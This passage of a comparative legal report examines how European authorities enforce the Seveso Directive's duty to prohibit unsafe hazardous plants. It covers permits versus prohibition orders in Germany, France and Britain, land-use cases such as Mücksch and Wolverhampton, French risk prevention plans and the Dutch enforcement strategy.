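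Collignon and Vleeskens consider the judgment favourable to companies and largely right. But they see a tension in Shell's position, because a company that says overfilling cannot cause a major accident has little need for an elaborate monitoring system to prevent one. A possible answer is that an overflow is costly and dirty even when it endangers nobody.

*LOD werkwijzer LEC industriële veiligheid*, a guide for Dutch inspectors from the Netherlands Institute for Public Safety (NIPV), allows a company to replace a standard safeguard if it can convincingly show that its own solution is at least as effective and reliable. The guide acknowledges that an inspector may find it hard to judge the company's argument on the spot. This is compatible with the court's approach as long as the authority really examines the argument, which the court found had not happened.

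If departing from an industry code does not by itself justify a demand for new equipment, it can hardly justify a prohibition order that closes a plant. The authority would therefore have to link the missing safeguard to a major accident that could happen on the site, and explain why the operator's other measures would not prevent it.

### An invented example

An imaginary fuel depot stores 30,000 tonnes of petrol, enough to put it in the upper tier. Its updated safety report is three months late. The tanks have high-level alarms but no independent overfill protection, and several delivery supervisors have had no training. The depot has had no accidents, and this is the first time inspectors have found any of these faults.

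| Approach | Late safety report | No independent overfill protection | Untrained staff | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wording | Optional ground | Grave, since petrol vapour can explode | Makes an overflow more likely | Prohibition of tank filling |
| German wording and practice | Optional ground | Main ground, with an expert's report | Hard to prove, so probably left out | Prohibition of tank filling, if the expert is clear |
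| Romania's criteria | Meets a criterion | Depends on the rules when the depot was built or modernised | No criterion of its own | Prohibition possible on the report alone |
| Norway's procedure | Perhaps a system deviation | Perhaps a serious system deviation | Perhaps a serious system deviation | Joint assessment by the authorities |
| Belgian respondent's view | A paper problem | A tangible problem | A managerial problem | Closer inspection first, prohibition if that fails |
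| Dutch courts' reasoning | Does not prove a danger | Authority must show that an overflow could cause a major accident | Weakens any reliance on human monitoring | An order for petrol tanks could probably stand |

Under the English wording, the authority could forbid filling the tanks until the operator had installed the device and trained the staff, without shutting the whole depot. This would remove the danger of an overflow and avoid the risks of emptying every tank in a hurry.

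The faults are also more serious together. Shell could defend its tanks without automatic protection partly because its staff monitored them in a disciplined way. The operator of the imaginary depot cannot use that defence, because the people who would have to notice a rising level have not learned how. The German respondent might leave the lack of training out of an order as too hard to prove, but including it here helps to answer the operator's most likely argument on the technical fault.

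If the depot stored diesel well below its flash point instead of petrol, the result could change. The authority could no longer assume that an overflow would produce an explosive cloud, and would have to base its case on a fire in the spilled fuel or on serious pollution of nearby water. The Belgian respondent would probably see even less reason to close the site. In Romania, the late safety report would still meet a criterion for prohibition.

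## Prohibition orders and operating permits

An authority can keep a dangerous plant shut by refusing it an operating permit or by prohibiting its operation. A plant that needs a permit may not run until the authority grants one, but where the law provides only for prohibition, the plant may run until the authority prohibits it.

| | Operating permit | Prohibition order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The operator, by applying | The authority, by issuing an order |
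| Who must prove what | The operator must show that the plant will meet the legal conditions | The authority must show that the operator's measures are seriously deficient |
| If the authority does nothing | The plant stays shut | The plant keeps running |

Under Seveso, the authority does not carry the whole burden of proof, because it can base its case on the operator's failure to prove, as Article 5 requires, that it has taken all necessary measures. But the authority still has to open the case and defend its order on appeal. Under a permit system, an official who doubts an application can ask for more information while the operator waits for a decision.

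If a staff shortage puts an authority six months behind, applicants under a permit system lose six months of production and will probably complain to a minister. The same delay under a prohibition system lets an unsafe plant run for six more months, and perhaps nobody complains, because the neighbours do not know that an inspection is overdue.

### Most sites face both

National law usually adds the permit that the Directive lacks, as the 2021 survey that Domján presented shows. It asked who issues the formal operating permit and whether the permit includes conditions related to hazardous substances:

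- Seven respondents answered that the Seveso competent authority issues a permit with such conditions.
- Six answered that another authority issues a permit with such conditions.
- Three answered that another authority issues a permit without them.
- Three gave other answers.

These answers total 19, although the survey had 20 respondents. Sixteen of the 19 described a formal permit, and 13 of these permits contained conditions on hazardous substances. A permit that only limits the quantity of chlorine on site would meet that description, so the 13 permit systems may not all examine safety management or emergency planning.

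The survey counted respondents, not sites, but permits are also the rule in Germany and France, which together have about 45% of the EU's Seveso establishments. Most European sites therefore probably need an authority's consent to start operating and can still receive a prohibition order later.

Domján also asked how authorities impose a ban. Half of the 20 respondents said the competent authority does so by its own decision. One relied solely on suspending or revoking the operating permit, while five could use either route. Two combined the authority's decision with a court prosecution, and two gave other answers. So although most countries have operating permits, most authorities can prohibit a plant's operation without suspending or revoking its permit.

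In one Belgian case, the authority stopped a company from operating by temporarily suspending its permit. The company repaired and modified its installations, and Seveso inspectors checked the work before the company could operate again. The company decided never to restart some parts of the plant. In Bulgaria, an authority revoked a permit after an accident.

In another case, apparently from Croatia, inspectors prohibited operation at a petrochemical site because the operator had started without approval of its safety report. The operator later obtained the approval and carried on. The missing approval was enough for the prohibition, so the inspectors did not have to prove that anything at the site was dangerous. An authority that relies only on the mandatory part of Article 19 would have to prove this.

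### Germany

Germany already had a permit system when Seveso II introduced the duty to prohibit. Under section 4 of the *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, a plant needs an immission-control permit if it is especially likely to harm the environment or endanger the neighbourhood. ("Immissions" are pollution, noise and similar effects where they reach people, property or nature.) The authority normally has seven months to decide, which it can extend once by up to three months. It can attach conditions to the permit, which replaces most other official consents the plant would need.

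Under section 15 of Germany's *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, the authority has one month to decide whether an ordinary change needs a permit. If the authority does not reply in that time, the operator may go ahead. For a change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the authority has two months, and the operator must wait for an answer even if the authority misses the deadline.

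Once the plant is running, the authority can intervene in several ways, which differ in how they affect the permit and who bears the cost.

| Measure | Main ground | Effect on the permit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later order, section 17 | The operator is not meeting its duties, or the public lacks sufficient protection | Permit remains, with new requirements | No clause for a proportionate order |
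| Prohibition, section 20(1a) | Major-accident measures are clearly inadequate | Permit remains, but the operator may not use all or part of it | No clause |
| Closure, section 20(2) | The operator built, ran or substantially changed the plant without the necessary permit | Permit was missing | No clause |
| Revocation, section 21 | One of five listed grounds | Permit ends, in whole or in part | Due on three of the five grounds |

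The authority owes compensation if it revokes a lawful permit because of new facts, because the law changed before the operator used the permit, or to prevent serious harm to the common good. The operator must apply for compensation. It covers losses from relying on the permit, as far as that reliance deserves protection, and cannot exceed what the permit was worth to the operator. The authority owes no compensation if the operator failed to meet a permit condition or if the authority had reserved the right to revoke.

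For example, an authority might learn that an explosion at a solvent plant could reach much further than anyone had calculated when the plant received its permit. If the authority revoked the permit because of these new facts, it would have to act within a year of learning them and might have to pay compensation. If the operator's measures were clearly inadequate for the larger explosion, the authority would instead have to prohibit operation, and no one-year limit or compensation clause would apply. The operator could restart after improving its measures.

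An authority therefore has a financial reason to prefer prohibition to revocation. That is fair when the operator can correct the fault, but otherwise the operator may be left with a permit it cannot use. Under section 18, a permit lapses if the plant has not operated for more than three years, unless the authority extends the period for good reason. Read literally, this rule could allow a long prohibition to end the permit without compensation.

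If a later order would be disproportionate, the authority should instead revoke the permit in whole or in part, provided that one of the three grounds that require compensation applies. This lets the public pay to end the risk from an old plant that complies with its permit but has become too dangerous for its surroundings. Once a permit is final, neighbours generally cannot use private law to demand that the plant close. They can only demand that the operator take precautions or, if those are not feasible, pay damages.

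The duty to prohibit entered the Act through an amendment of October 1998. According to Schmidt (1999), in *Das Fünfte Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundes Immissionsschutzgesetzes*, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, wanted to delete "eindeutig" ("clearly") from the threshold. The word stayed because its supporters thought prohibition could not remain a last resort without it. Schmidt observes that the provision appears to leave the authority no room for judgement, but that "clearly" indirectly gives it some. The argument for keeping the word makes sense in a country where an authority has usually examined the plant before it starts, but it is weaker elsewhere.

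The 1998 amendment introduced a matching duty to prohibit the operation of installations on German Seveso sites that need no immission-control permit. The Bundesrat also wanted operators of all permit-free installations to notify the authority before start-up, whether or not the installations held dangerous substances. The federal government objected that notification would then function as a permit procedure, and the legislature limited the notification duty to installations on Seveso sites.

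The objection is only partly convincing. Officials learn from a notification that a plant exists, but the operator need not wait for their answer unless the law requires it. Germany has since created a special accident-law permit for some of these installations, including new ones that would stand too close to their neighbours.

### France

France regulates hazardous sites as classified installations (*installations classées*), and the most hazardous need an environmental authorisation from the prefect, who represents the central government in each department. The applicant must submit a hazard study (*étude de dangers*), which analyses possible accidents and the measures against them. The prefect sets the operating requirements in the authorisation and can add more later. Since 2017 the authorisation has combined several environmental consents that operators previously had to obtain separately.

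If the operator breaches a requirement, article L. 171-8 of the Environmental Code obliges the prefect to serve a formal notice (*mise en demeure*) with a deadline. If the operator misses the deadline, the prefect may suspend operation until it complies in full. The prefect may also impose fines or daily penalties, make the operator deposit the cost of the work with the state, or have the work done at the operator's expense. In an emergency, the prefect can immediately order measures against serious and imminent danger. The operator must keep paying its staff during a suspension, so employees have one less reason to oppose the suspension.

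The authorisation remains valid during a suspension, much as a German permit remains valid during a prohibition. However, suspension under L. 171-8 depends on the breach of a requirement, whereas prohibition under Article 19 of the Directive depends on the quality of the operator's measures. If a plant complies with every requirement but the requirements do not cover a serious danger, the prefect can add a new requirement and then enforce it. The minister responsible for classified installations can also suspend a plant that presents dangers unknown when it was authorised.

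The wording also differs, since L. 171-8 provides that the prefect "may" suspend operation, while Article 19 requires the member state to prohibit it. A prefect who finds seriously deficient measures therefore has to use a discretionary power to meet a mandatory duty. The French system can meet that duty, but only if the prefect treats suspension as the required sanction.

In France, when a plant lacks the necessary authorisation, the prefect gives the operator at most one year to put its legal position in order. The prefect may suspend operation in the meantime; otherwise, the plant may continue to run while its application is pending. German law is stricter, since the authority should normally order such a plant to close.

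### Britain

Britain has no general operating licence for chemical sites. It relies on the COMAH regulations, which combine the duty to prohibit with checks before an upper-tier site starts up. The operator must send the competent authority a safety report before construction and further information before operation, and must wait for the authority's conclusions before starting each stage.

During these stages the system works much like a permit system, because a late answer from the authority delays the operator. But the authority's conclusions are not an approval. If the authority finds weaknesses that are not serious enough for a prohibition, the operator may start up and correct them later. Once the site is running, the authority has to act to stop it.

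Britain has chosen not to require a licence for chemical sites, but its law is stricter for some other hazardous industries. A nuclear site needs a licence, and an offshore oil or gas installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted the operator's safety case, a document similar to a safety report.

Lower-tier sites, which need no safety report, can start operating without waiting for the authority's conclusions. Many British sites still need other consents, which do not replace their COMAH duties. Some industrial activities require an environmental permit, which the Environment Agency usually issues in England, and planning law requires consent to store large quantities of hazardous substances.

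The Environment Agency is also part of the COMAH competent authority, so it can easily compare the environmental permit with the safety report. Its usual partner, the Health and Safety Executive, has no permit of its own to suspend, so it needs a prohibition notice to stop a plant on safety grounds.

### Overlap with industrial-emissions permits

EU law requires permits for many large plants under the Industrial Emissions Directive (2010/75/EU), not under Seveso. The Industrial Emissions Directive covers about 55,000 industrial plants and livestock farms in Europe, about 13,000 of them in Germany, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026).

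The Industrial Emissions Directive applies to sites based on their activity and usually its capacity, while Seveso applies based on the quantity of dangerous substances. A large pig farm may need an industrial-emissions permit without being a Seveso site. A petrol depot may be an upper-tier Seveso site without needing that permit, because fuel storage alone is not a listed activity. A large chemical works is often subject to both directives.

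On such a site, the permit authority and the Seveso inspectors may examine the same equipment, because the Industrial Emissions Directive also requires operators to take the necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. Both directives can oblige an authority to stop a plant, but in different circumstances. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, the authority must do so when a breach of the permit conditions creates an immediate danger to health or threatens an immediate and significant effect on the environment. The duty under Seveso does not depend on a permit breach or an immediate danger.

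Germany recently tightened section 20(1), which now requires the authority to prohibit operation "unverzüglich" (without delay) in cases of immediate danger. Gleiss Lutz's *Updated Industrial Emissions Directive* reports that the Bundestag passed the amending act on 9 July 2026 and that most of it took effect on 21 October. The act did not change the substance of the Seveso duty in section 20(1a), which still does not expressly require the authority to act without delay.

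A serious fault can go uncorrected when the permit authority and the Seveso inspectors each have a plausible reason to wait for the other. For example, a chemical works might not have tested its overfill alarms for years, under a permit that requires the alarms but does not mention testing. The permit authority sees no breach and no immediate danger, so it takes no action. The Seveso inspectors think the fault is serious, but they expect the office that issued the permit to tighten it, so the plant keeps running.

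The survey suggests that the conditions for this are common. In nine of the 19 answers on permits, an authority other than the Seveso competent authority issued them. When Domján asked who can initiate a prohibition, ten respondents named only the Seveso inspectorate, two named only another Seveso authority, five named both, and two gave other answers. If two bodies hold the power, one can catch a dangerous plant that the other misses, but it is also easier for each to assume that the other will act.

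No respondent described a case of this happening, so the risk is inferred from how countries divide the work. However, an Italian respondent noted that ISPRA, the national environmental institute, does not always receive information about local decisions. In Italy, regional technical committees within the fire service are responsible for upper-tier sites and the regions for lower-tier ones.

Many German authorities handle both permits and enforcement. BMUV's *Bericht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), a report from the federal environment ministry to the European Commission, lists regional authorities that issue immission-control permits, evaluate safety reports and impose sanctions. Combining these roles reduces the risk that each office waits for the other to act. However, the office that granted a permit may find it awkward to conclude a few years later that the plant is clearly unsafe,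 especially if the fault was there when it granted the permit.

Where different authorities handle operating permits and prohibition orders, national law should at least make one authority responsible for deciding whether to prohibit operation and require the permit authority to pass on what it learns. Article 19 supports this because it imposes the duty on the member state as a whole, so a state cannot excuse its failure to stop a seriously deficient plant by saying that two authorities were each waiting for the other to act.

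### Can a prohibition power replace a licence?

When officials know a site well, a prohibition power can do most of what a permit does, and some things better. The authority can use it to stop a plant that has deteriorated since it opened, or to stop one unit without reopening the legal status of the whole site. A permit records a decision made on a particular day, and German permits normally have no end date, so an authority that relied only on the original examination would miss corroded pipes, staff departures and changes in how the operator runs the plant.

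Prohibition also avoids the compensation that a German operator can claim for some permit revocations. A government that introduced licences for an existing industry might therefore gain control over new plants but find it more expensive to close old ones. It could limit that cost by issuing short-term permits or reserving the right to revoke them.

A licence has a clear advantage before start-up because the operator has to explain the design while it is still cheap to change, and the authority can refuse permission without putting anyone out of work. An authority that first sees a problem in a finished plant may hesitate to call it serious when jobs, contracts and perhaps a town's fuel supply depend on the plant.

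The British rules show that part of this advantage is available without a licence. If an upper-tier operator must submit a report and wait for the authority's conclusions, the authority has time to examine the site and prohibit it from starting operations. Without the duty to wait, the site could open before the authority had finished its examination.

An authority cannot prohibit operation without evidence, which it gets from the operator's documents, inspections or an accident. An operator that never notifies the authority supplies no documents and may not be inspected. Failure to notify is itself a ground for an optional prohibition, but only after somebody discovers the site. Under a licence requirement, somebody still has to discover the site, but the violation is much easier to prove because an inspector only has to ask for the licence.

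Safety reports can be missing or out of date even in a country with operating permits. BMUV reported that six of Germany's roughly 1,180 upper-tier sites had no safety report during the 2019–2022 period, and that 58 had not updated theirs in five years. Some of the sites without reports had only recently moved into the upper tier, and the authorities had reminded operators of their duties. A shortage of experts to write or check the reports also caused delays.

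In some cases the safety report was not yet available because inspections or other checks had only just revealed that the site belonged in the upper tier. Germany's permit system had not ensured that these sites were classified correctly. Until the checks, nobody knew that safety reports were due, so the authorities could not have reviewed them.

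## Prohibition orders and land-use control

A chemical plant can become more dangerous without any change on site if people move closer to it. The Directive deals with this mainly through Article 13, on land-use planning.

### What Article 13 requires

Under Article 13, the European Parliament and Council require member states to consider major accidents in their land-use policies and to control three kinds of project:

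- new establishments
- modifications to existing establishments that could significantly affect major-accident hazards
- new homes, public places and transport routes near establishments, if they could cause a major accident or make one more likely or more harmful

In the long term, these policies must take account of the need for "appropriate safety distances" between establishments and places where people live or gather. The Directive gives no distance in metres and no method for calculating one.

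The safety distance around an existing establishment may already be too short. Article 13 therefore also refers to additional technical measures under Article 5 to keep the risks from increasing. For example, an operator might store less chlorine or enclose an unloading bay to contain leaks.

Planning officials are rarely experts on chemical accidents, so member states must set up procedures for them to consult the competent authority. Upper-tier operators provide information for siting decisions in their safety reports, and lower-tier operators must provide it if the authority asks. The public concerned may comment on an individual project, such as a building near a plant, before the decision, and the authority must publish its reasons. Article 19 gives the public no formal say in whether a plant should stop operating.

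### The garden centre in Darmstadt

In *Land Hessen v Franz Mücksch OHG* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how far the distance rule binds a planning authority. The company Franz Mücksch wanted to build a garden centre on a plot then used for scrap-metal recycling, on an industrial estate in Darmstadt, Germany. About 250 metres away, Merck ran a chemical plant that used chlorine. Shops, workshops and a hotel already stood around the plot. An expert report for the city later drew a boundary around Merck's installations based on their potential hazards, and the whole plot lay inside it.

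The area had no development plan. Under section 34 of the German Building Code, a project in such an area was permissible if it fitted in with its surroundings and met a few other requirements, such as healthy living and working conditions. According to the German court, this left the city no discretion to consider the distance from Merck. The city gave preliminary permission, and Merck successfully objected. Mücksch then won in two courts, and Merck and the state of Hesse appealed to the Federal Administrative Court. That court asked the CJEU whether the distance rule applied to an authority with no discretion, and whether it required the authority to refuse permission.

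The CJEU held that Article 12(1) of the 1996 Directive, whose wording was close to that of today's Article 13, applies to the authority that issues building permits. Otherwise, a member state could avoid the rule by having no development plan.

The authority does not have to refuse every project inside the appropriate distance, because the Directive only requires it to "take account" of the need for distance. It can consider the substances on site, the likelihood and consequences of an accident, how heavily the public would use the new building, and how easily emergency teams could reach it. It may also consider social and economic factors. But national law may not force the authority to grant permission if nobody has assessed the hazards, either in a plan or for the individual project.

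An official with an application for a building near a Seveso site should check whether a land-use plan has already settled the appropriate distance between the two. If it has, the official need not examine it again, according to Chemie Technik's *Consultation Distances as a New Killer Argument*. If it has not, the official needs an estimate of the distance, usually from an expert. The official may still permit a project inside that distance, but only after weighing the hazard against the reasons for building. Chemie Technik reports that many German plans do not settle the distance and that the subject overwhelms many permit officials.

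The ruling prevents an authority from ignoring the danger, but it does little to stop a site from being gradually surrounded by buildings. The German court had asked about a plot where several comparable buildings already stood no further, or not much further, from the plant, and the CJEU held that the authority did not have to refuse permission there. The next developer can make the same argument and cite the garden centre as another existing building. Twenty such buildings can add a lot to the number of people at risk, even if each adds little. Only a plan for the whole area is likely to address this cumulative effect.

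### A well-run plant with new neighbours

Suppose a plant using chlorine opened among fields in 1975, and the council has since allowed 400 homes within 300 metres of it. The operator tests its alarms, trains its staff and submits its safety reports on time. Do the new homes make the operator's safety measures seriously deficient?

The argument against prohibition rests on the wording of Article 19, which refers to "the measures taken by the operator". The operator did not build the homes or permit them. A prohibition would make the operator bear the consequences of a planning authority's decision, perhaps one it had opposed, as Merck did in Darmstadt.

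This argument is right about who must have failed, but the surroundings still affect what the operator has to do. The Directive defines a major accident partly by serious danger to human health or the environment, so a leak that would once have drifted over empty fields may become a major accident when it reaches homes. Article 5 requires the operator to limit the consequences for people, and Article 13 refers back to Article 5 for additional technical measures. Measures that were sufficient in 1975 may therefore be insufficient now, and the operator has to prove that they are still sufficient. In the question it referred in *Mücksch*, the German court also assumed that a new building can lead to additional requirements for the operator, which helps explain why a chemical company would go to court over a garden centre.

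Romania's location criteria fit this reading. Because of the 400 homes, the authorities could require measures to reduce the impact, frequency and risk of a major accident. According to *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania*, failure to carry out these measures could lead to a ban. An operator that carried them all out would not face a ban on this ground, even if the homes were still too close.

The Romanian example therefore does not really conflict with the view that Article 19 concerns only what the operator does. The broader suggestion in the 2021 survey contradicts that view, because it would make the new homes themselves a serious deficiency.

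The hardest case is an operator that has taken every available measure but whose plant could still leak enough chlorine to kill people in the nearest street. Article 19 does not require the authority to show that the operator is at fault, and Article 5 requires the operator to take "all necessary measures". Together, the two articles could be read as requiring the operator to keep reducing its chlorine stock until the nearby homes are safe, even if the plant can no longer run.

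Closing a plant is always the most effective way to prevent an accident there, so an argument for closure based on effectiveness would apply to every plant. If Article 19 required closure whenever homes were too close, the long-term approach in Article 13 would have little purpose. In *Mücksch*, the CJEU treated missing distances as something for authorities to introduce over time. It also held that authorities cannot impose newly established distances on existing developments.

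Article 19 is probably best read as applying when the operator has failed to take a feasible measure that would help prevent or limit a major accident. Holding a smaller stock of dangerous substances is feasible if the plant can run on it. It is less clear whether Article 19 should apply if the plant could run on a smaller stock only at a loss. *Mücksch* does not help here, because nobody in that case was trying to close Merck's plant.

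### The French prevention plans

France has a separate procedure for plants and homes that are already too close together. A law of 30 July 2003 created technological risk prevention plans (*plans de prévention des risques technologiques*, or PPRT) after the 2001 explosion at the AZF factory in Toulouse. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the plans are meant to deal with situations inherited from the past. They cover upper-tier sites that already existed in July 2003.

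The most detailed review of the plans is in the Cour des comptes' *Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement*, a report by France's national audit court. The state prepares each plan from the operators' hazard studies, and the prefect approves it after a public inquiry. The plan restricts future building and can also change what is already there, in four ways:

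- **Expropriation:** the authorities must buy out owners where the danger is gravest, particularly where an accident could kill people quickly.
- **Optional sale:** in some other dangerous areas, owners can require the authorities to buy their property, normally within six years.
- **Compulsory works:** owners must strengthen their homes, for example by putting film on the windows to hold broken glass during an explosion.
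- **Extra measures on site:** the operator must reduce the danger further, if this costs less than the purchases it would avoid.

In 24 plans, the authorities required extra safety measures at the plants. These cost €364 million, of which the state paid €138 million. Buying out the neighbours instead would have cost €1.5 billion, about four times as much. That ratio does not apply to plants in general, because the law allows these measures only where they are cheaper than buyouts. But it suggests that authorities should look for changes at the plant before they move anyone.

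The government told the Assemblée nationale that compulsory works on homes are a last resort. Operators first reduce the risk at source under the ordinary rules for classified installations, entirely at their own expense. For expropriations and optional sales, the state, local authorities and operators normally pay a third each if the total is €30 million or less. Above that, the law caps the local authorities' share.

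For works on homes, the owner receives a tax credit of 40%, while the operator and local authorities together pay at least another 50%. On a bill of €15,000, the tax credit would cover €6,000 and the operator and local authorities would pay €3,750 each, leaving the owner to pay up to €1,500. The subsidies apply only to the first €20,000 of eligible costs. The plans cannot order works on schools or other public buildings, whose owners must pay for any strengthening themselves.

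The plans have taken much longer than parliament intended. The 2003 law set a deadline of July 2008 for approving all of them, but one was still awaiting approval in September 2023, when 379 were in force. By July 2023, the authorities had completed 81 of the 100 home expropriations the plans required. Of the 262 optional home sales, 145 had gone through, and many owners had not asked to sell. By July 2022, owners had carried out compulsory works in 2,581 of the 12,039 homes eligible for help with them.

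Money explains only part of the delay. In January 2026, the parliamentarian Boumertit told the government in *Vallée de la chimie* that owners in Saint-Fons, near Lyon, had secured only 28% of the 815 homes concerned, even though public bodies and industry pay the full cost of the works. He blamed the scheme's complexity, difficulty in persuading owners, and social and language problems. A few weeks earlier, a reactor explosion at the Elkem Silicones plant in the same town had killed two workers, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Bilan de l'action 2025 de l'inspection des installations classées* (2026).

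The tax credit ends on 31 December 2026, and works under plans approved before 2016 are due the next day. In August 2026 another parliamentarian, Corbière, asked the government in *Maintien du soutien financier de l'État aux travaux prescrits par les PPRT* whether it would continue the support. Owners who have not done the works remain exposed, and without an extension they would also have to pay much more.

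### Hazardous substances consent and the Wolverhampton case

Britain uses planning law to control both the substances on a site and the buildings around it. Under the Planning (Hazardous Substances) Act 1990, a site needs hazardous substances consent to hold more than a set quantity of any such substance. When deciding whether to grant consent, the local authority must consider the current and likely future uses of nearby land. It can later revoke or modify the consent if it considers this "expedient", but it must pay compensation for the resulting losses.

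These rules were part of the background to the UK Supreme Court case *R (Health & Safety Executive) v Wolverhampton City Council* (2012). In August 2008 the council gave a developer permission for four blocks of student accommodation. The nearest, block D, was to stand about 95 metres from a site that stored liquefied petroleum gas. HSE, the safety regulator, had advised against permission. The council was free to reject that advice, but it did so without consulting HSE further or obtaining its own safety assessment. It also failed to give HSE the advance notice the law required.

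HSE found out in December, when work on block D had not begun but the other three blocks were well advanced. It asked the council to revoke or modify the permission under section 97 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. The council refused, partly because it would have had to compensate the developer for all four blocks. It had not considered stopping block D alone, and the Court of Appeal held that this was irrational.

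HSE won on that point but appealed to the UK Supreme Court on another, arguing that the council should not consider compensation at all when it reconsidered its decision. The court unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Carnwath reasoned that a public authority with a discretionary power must generally consider what using that power would cost the public, and whether a cheaper method would achieve the same aim.

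Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Ct issues key ruling on revocation of planning permissions and costs* quotes Lord Carnwath's view in the judgment that, when there is an imminent threat to public security, "cost could rarely be a valid reason for doing nothing". Cost could still affect a council's choice between effective options. Lord Carnwath identified at least three in Wolverhampton: stopping block D, limiting the gas at the storage site, or buying the site and removing the installation. All three would have led to a claim for compensation.

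He did not name a prohibition order among the options. Such an order depends on deficient safety measures, whereas HSE complained that the council had allowed students to live too close to the gas. The court's reasoning on cost is also hard to apply to Article 19, because the authority has no discretion once it finds a serious deficiency.

The case also shows why it would be unwise to treat new neighbours alone as a serious deficiency. If they were, a council could approve homes against safety advice and avoid paying compensation, while HSE closed the plant at the operator's expense. Under section 97, the council has to pay for correcting its own mistake, even if a government minister makes the revocation order, so it has a reason to take HSE's advice seriously before granting permission.

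### Who acts and who pays

| Tool | What it changes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a building permit | Keeps new neighbours away | The developer loses the project |
| French expropriation or optional sale | Moves existing neighbours | State, local authorities and operator |
| French works on homes | Protects people inside their homes | State, local authorities, operator and sometimes the owner |
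| British revocation of planning permission | Stops unfinished buildings | The council compensates the developer |
| British revocation of hazardous substances consent | Removes or limits the substance | The authority compensates for losses |
| Prohibition under Article 19 | Stops the plant, or part of it, while its measures are seriously deficient | Mainly the operator |

Land-use planning works best before anyone builds, when refusing permission causes the least disruption and nobody has to move. Prohibition orders are for operators that have failed to control the danger on their own sites. Neither helps much when homes already surround a well-run plant.

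For the imaginary chlorine plant, the planning authority should stop approving homes nearby, and the competent authority should ask for a review of the safety report. The 400 new homes are a new fact that justifies the review. It may identify feasible measures, such as a smaller stock of chlorine, which the competent authority can then require. If the operator refuses and the shortfall in safety measures is serious, the competent authority must prohibit operation of at least the part concerned. If the operator complies and the nearest homes are still in grave danger, somebody has to buy out either the homes or the plant, probably with much of the money coming from the public.

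## How inspectors escalate from warning to shutdown

Authorities rarely start with a prohibition order. When inspectors find a fault, they usually ask the operator to correct it, and turn to heavier measures if the operator does not. An Italian respondent told Domján in the 2021 survey that Italian law usually requires such a request, with a deadline, before a prohibition. The Dutch national enforcement strategy for Seveso sites sets out the steps from a warning letter to a forced stop.

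Dutch regulators agreed the first version of the strategy in December 2012 and completed its first full revision in April 2026. For the revision, a project group used enforcement data, a survey and interviews to study how regulators had applied the strategy from 2018 to 2023. The group changed the text based on its findings, but the strategy does not include the figures.

An authority commits itself to the strategy by adopting it as policy. The northern province of Drenthe did so in June 2026. Veiligheidsregio Rotterdam-Rijnmond, the safety region that prepares for fires and disasters in the Rotterdam port area, adopted it in July in its *Beleidsregel Landelijke Handhavingsstrategie Seveso-inrichtingen (LHS Seveso-inrichtingen)* (2026). Both decisions took effect on 1 September.

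### A ban that already applies

Article 19 binds member states, but Dutch law puts the prohibition directly on the operator, who can therefore break it before any official has visited. Article 4.9(3) of the *Besluit activiteiten leefomgeving*, a decree on activities that affect the environment, forbids anyone to run all or part of a Seveso site if the necessary measures are missing or "duidelijk onvoldoende" (clearly inadequate).

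An operator cannot argue that it was free to run the plant until somebody told it to stop. But an operator with poor safety measures will seldom admit that they are clearly inadequate, so in practice the plant usually keeps running until an authority orders the operator to obey the ban.

Three kinds of regulator supervise a Dutch Seveso site. The Netherlands Labour Authority protects people on the site. The environmental authority, usually the provincial government, protects the neighbours and the environment. The safety region checks that the operator supplies the information needed for disaster planning, but has no power to enforce the ban on operation.

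The regulators must agree on who acts, because Dutch courts generally do not allow two administrative sanctions at once when one would end the violation. The regulator responsible for the threatened interest normally takes the case. If a fault threatens both workers and neighbours, the inspectors look for the regulator with the most effective powers. These rules are only guidance, but the strategy does not allow an immediate threat to continue while officials sort out the legal basis.

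If the regulator with the necessary power is not at the inspection, those present must report the fault to it, if possible by telephone straight away. The absent regulator must then establish the violation for itself before it can enforce. This should seldom delay a ban, because the main regulators attend nearly all planned inspections. According to BRZO+'s *Monitor naleving en handhaving Brzo-bedrijven 2020*, the environmental authority attended all but one that year, and the labour inspectorate attended 98%.

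### How inspectors grade a violation

Inspectors first decide whether there is a violation. If a safety system works on the whole but could be better, they record a "deviation" and expect the company to act. If the company does nothing, the deviation can become a violation, though only of the lightest grade. Inspectors still record a violation if the company corrects it during the visit, or had already found it and started repairs.

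They then place each violation in one of three categories, according to how much it threatens to cause a major accident or make one worse.

| Category | Finding | Usual first response | If the fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate threat of a major accident, or an irreversible risk of one | Stop the activity at once, with no repair period | Collect and raise the penalty, or intervene directly; criminal report possible |
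| 2 | No immediate threat, but clearly inadequate measures | Usually a penalty order, sometimes a fine or an order to obey the operating ban | Collect and raise the penalty, or intervene directly |
| 3 | Very small threat, lighter shortcomings | Usually a warning letter or formal demand | Penalty order or fine |

A penalty order (*last onder dwangsom*) requires the company to pay a set sum if it misses the order's deadline. Under the heavier *last onder bestuursdwang*, the authority itself can end the violation.

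A violation must meet two tests to fall into Category 1. First, a safeguard meant to prevent a major accident or reduce its effects must have failed or be missing, creating a very clear risk of a major accident, an unwanted release or an escalation. Second, there must be serious danger, either from work that is under way or about to start, or because the safeguards for fighting an accident do not work. Danger to emergency crews counts towards the second test.

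Suppose a petrol tank has lost its overfill protection. If a ship is pumping petrol into it, the fault probably belongs in category 1. If the tank is empty and the operator has locked its inlet valve, nothing can overflow, so the same fault would probably belong in a lower category.

The strategy defines categories 2 and 3 in less detail than category 1. Inspectors rely on a table in their handbook to assess whether the safety system suits the site, whether staff apply it, and whether the equipment is modern enough and in good condition. A rating of "insufficient" leads to category 2 or 3, and "seriously insufficient" leads to category 2 unless the violation meets the tests for category 1.

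Category 2 refers to "clearly inadequate" measures, the same phrase that triggers the operating ban in Article 4.9(3), yet the normal response is to give the company a reasonable time for repairs. Read literally, the two texts would require a ban for every category 2 violation, and there were 178 of those in 2020. Regulators evidently do not read them that way, since the Dutch respondent to the 2021 survey described only a few announced bans.

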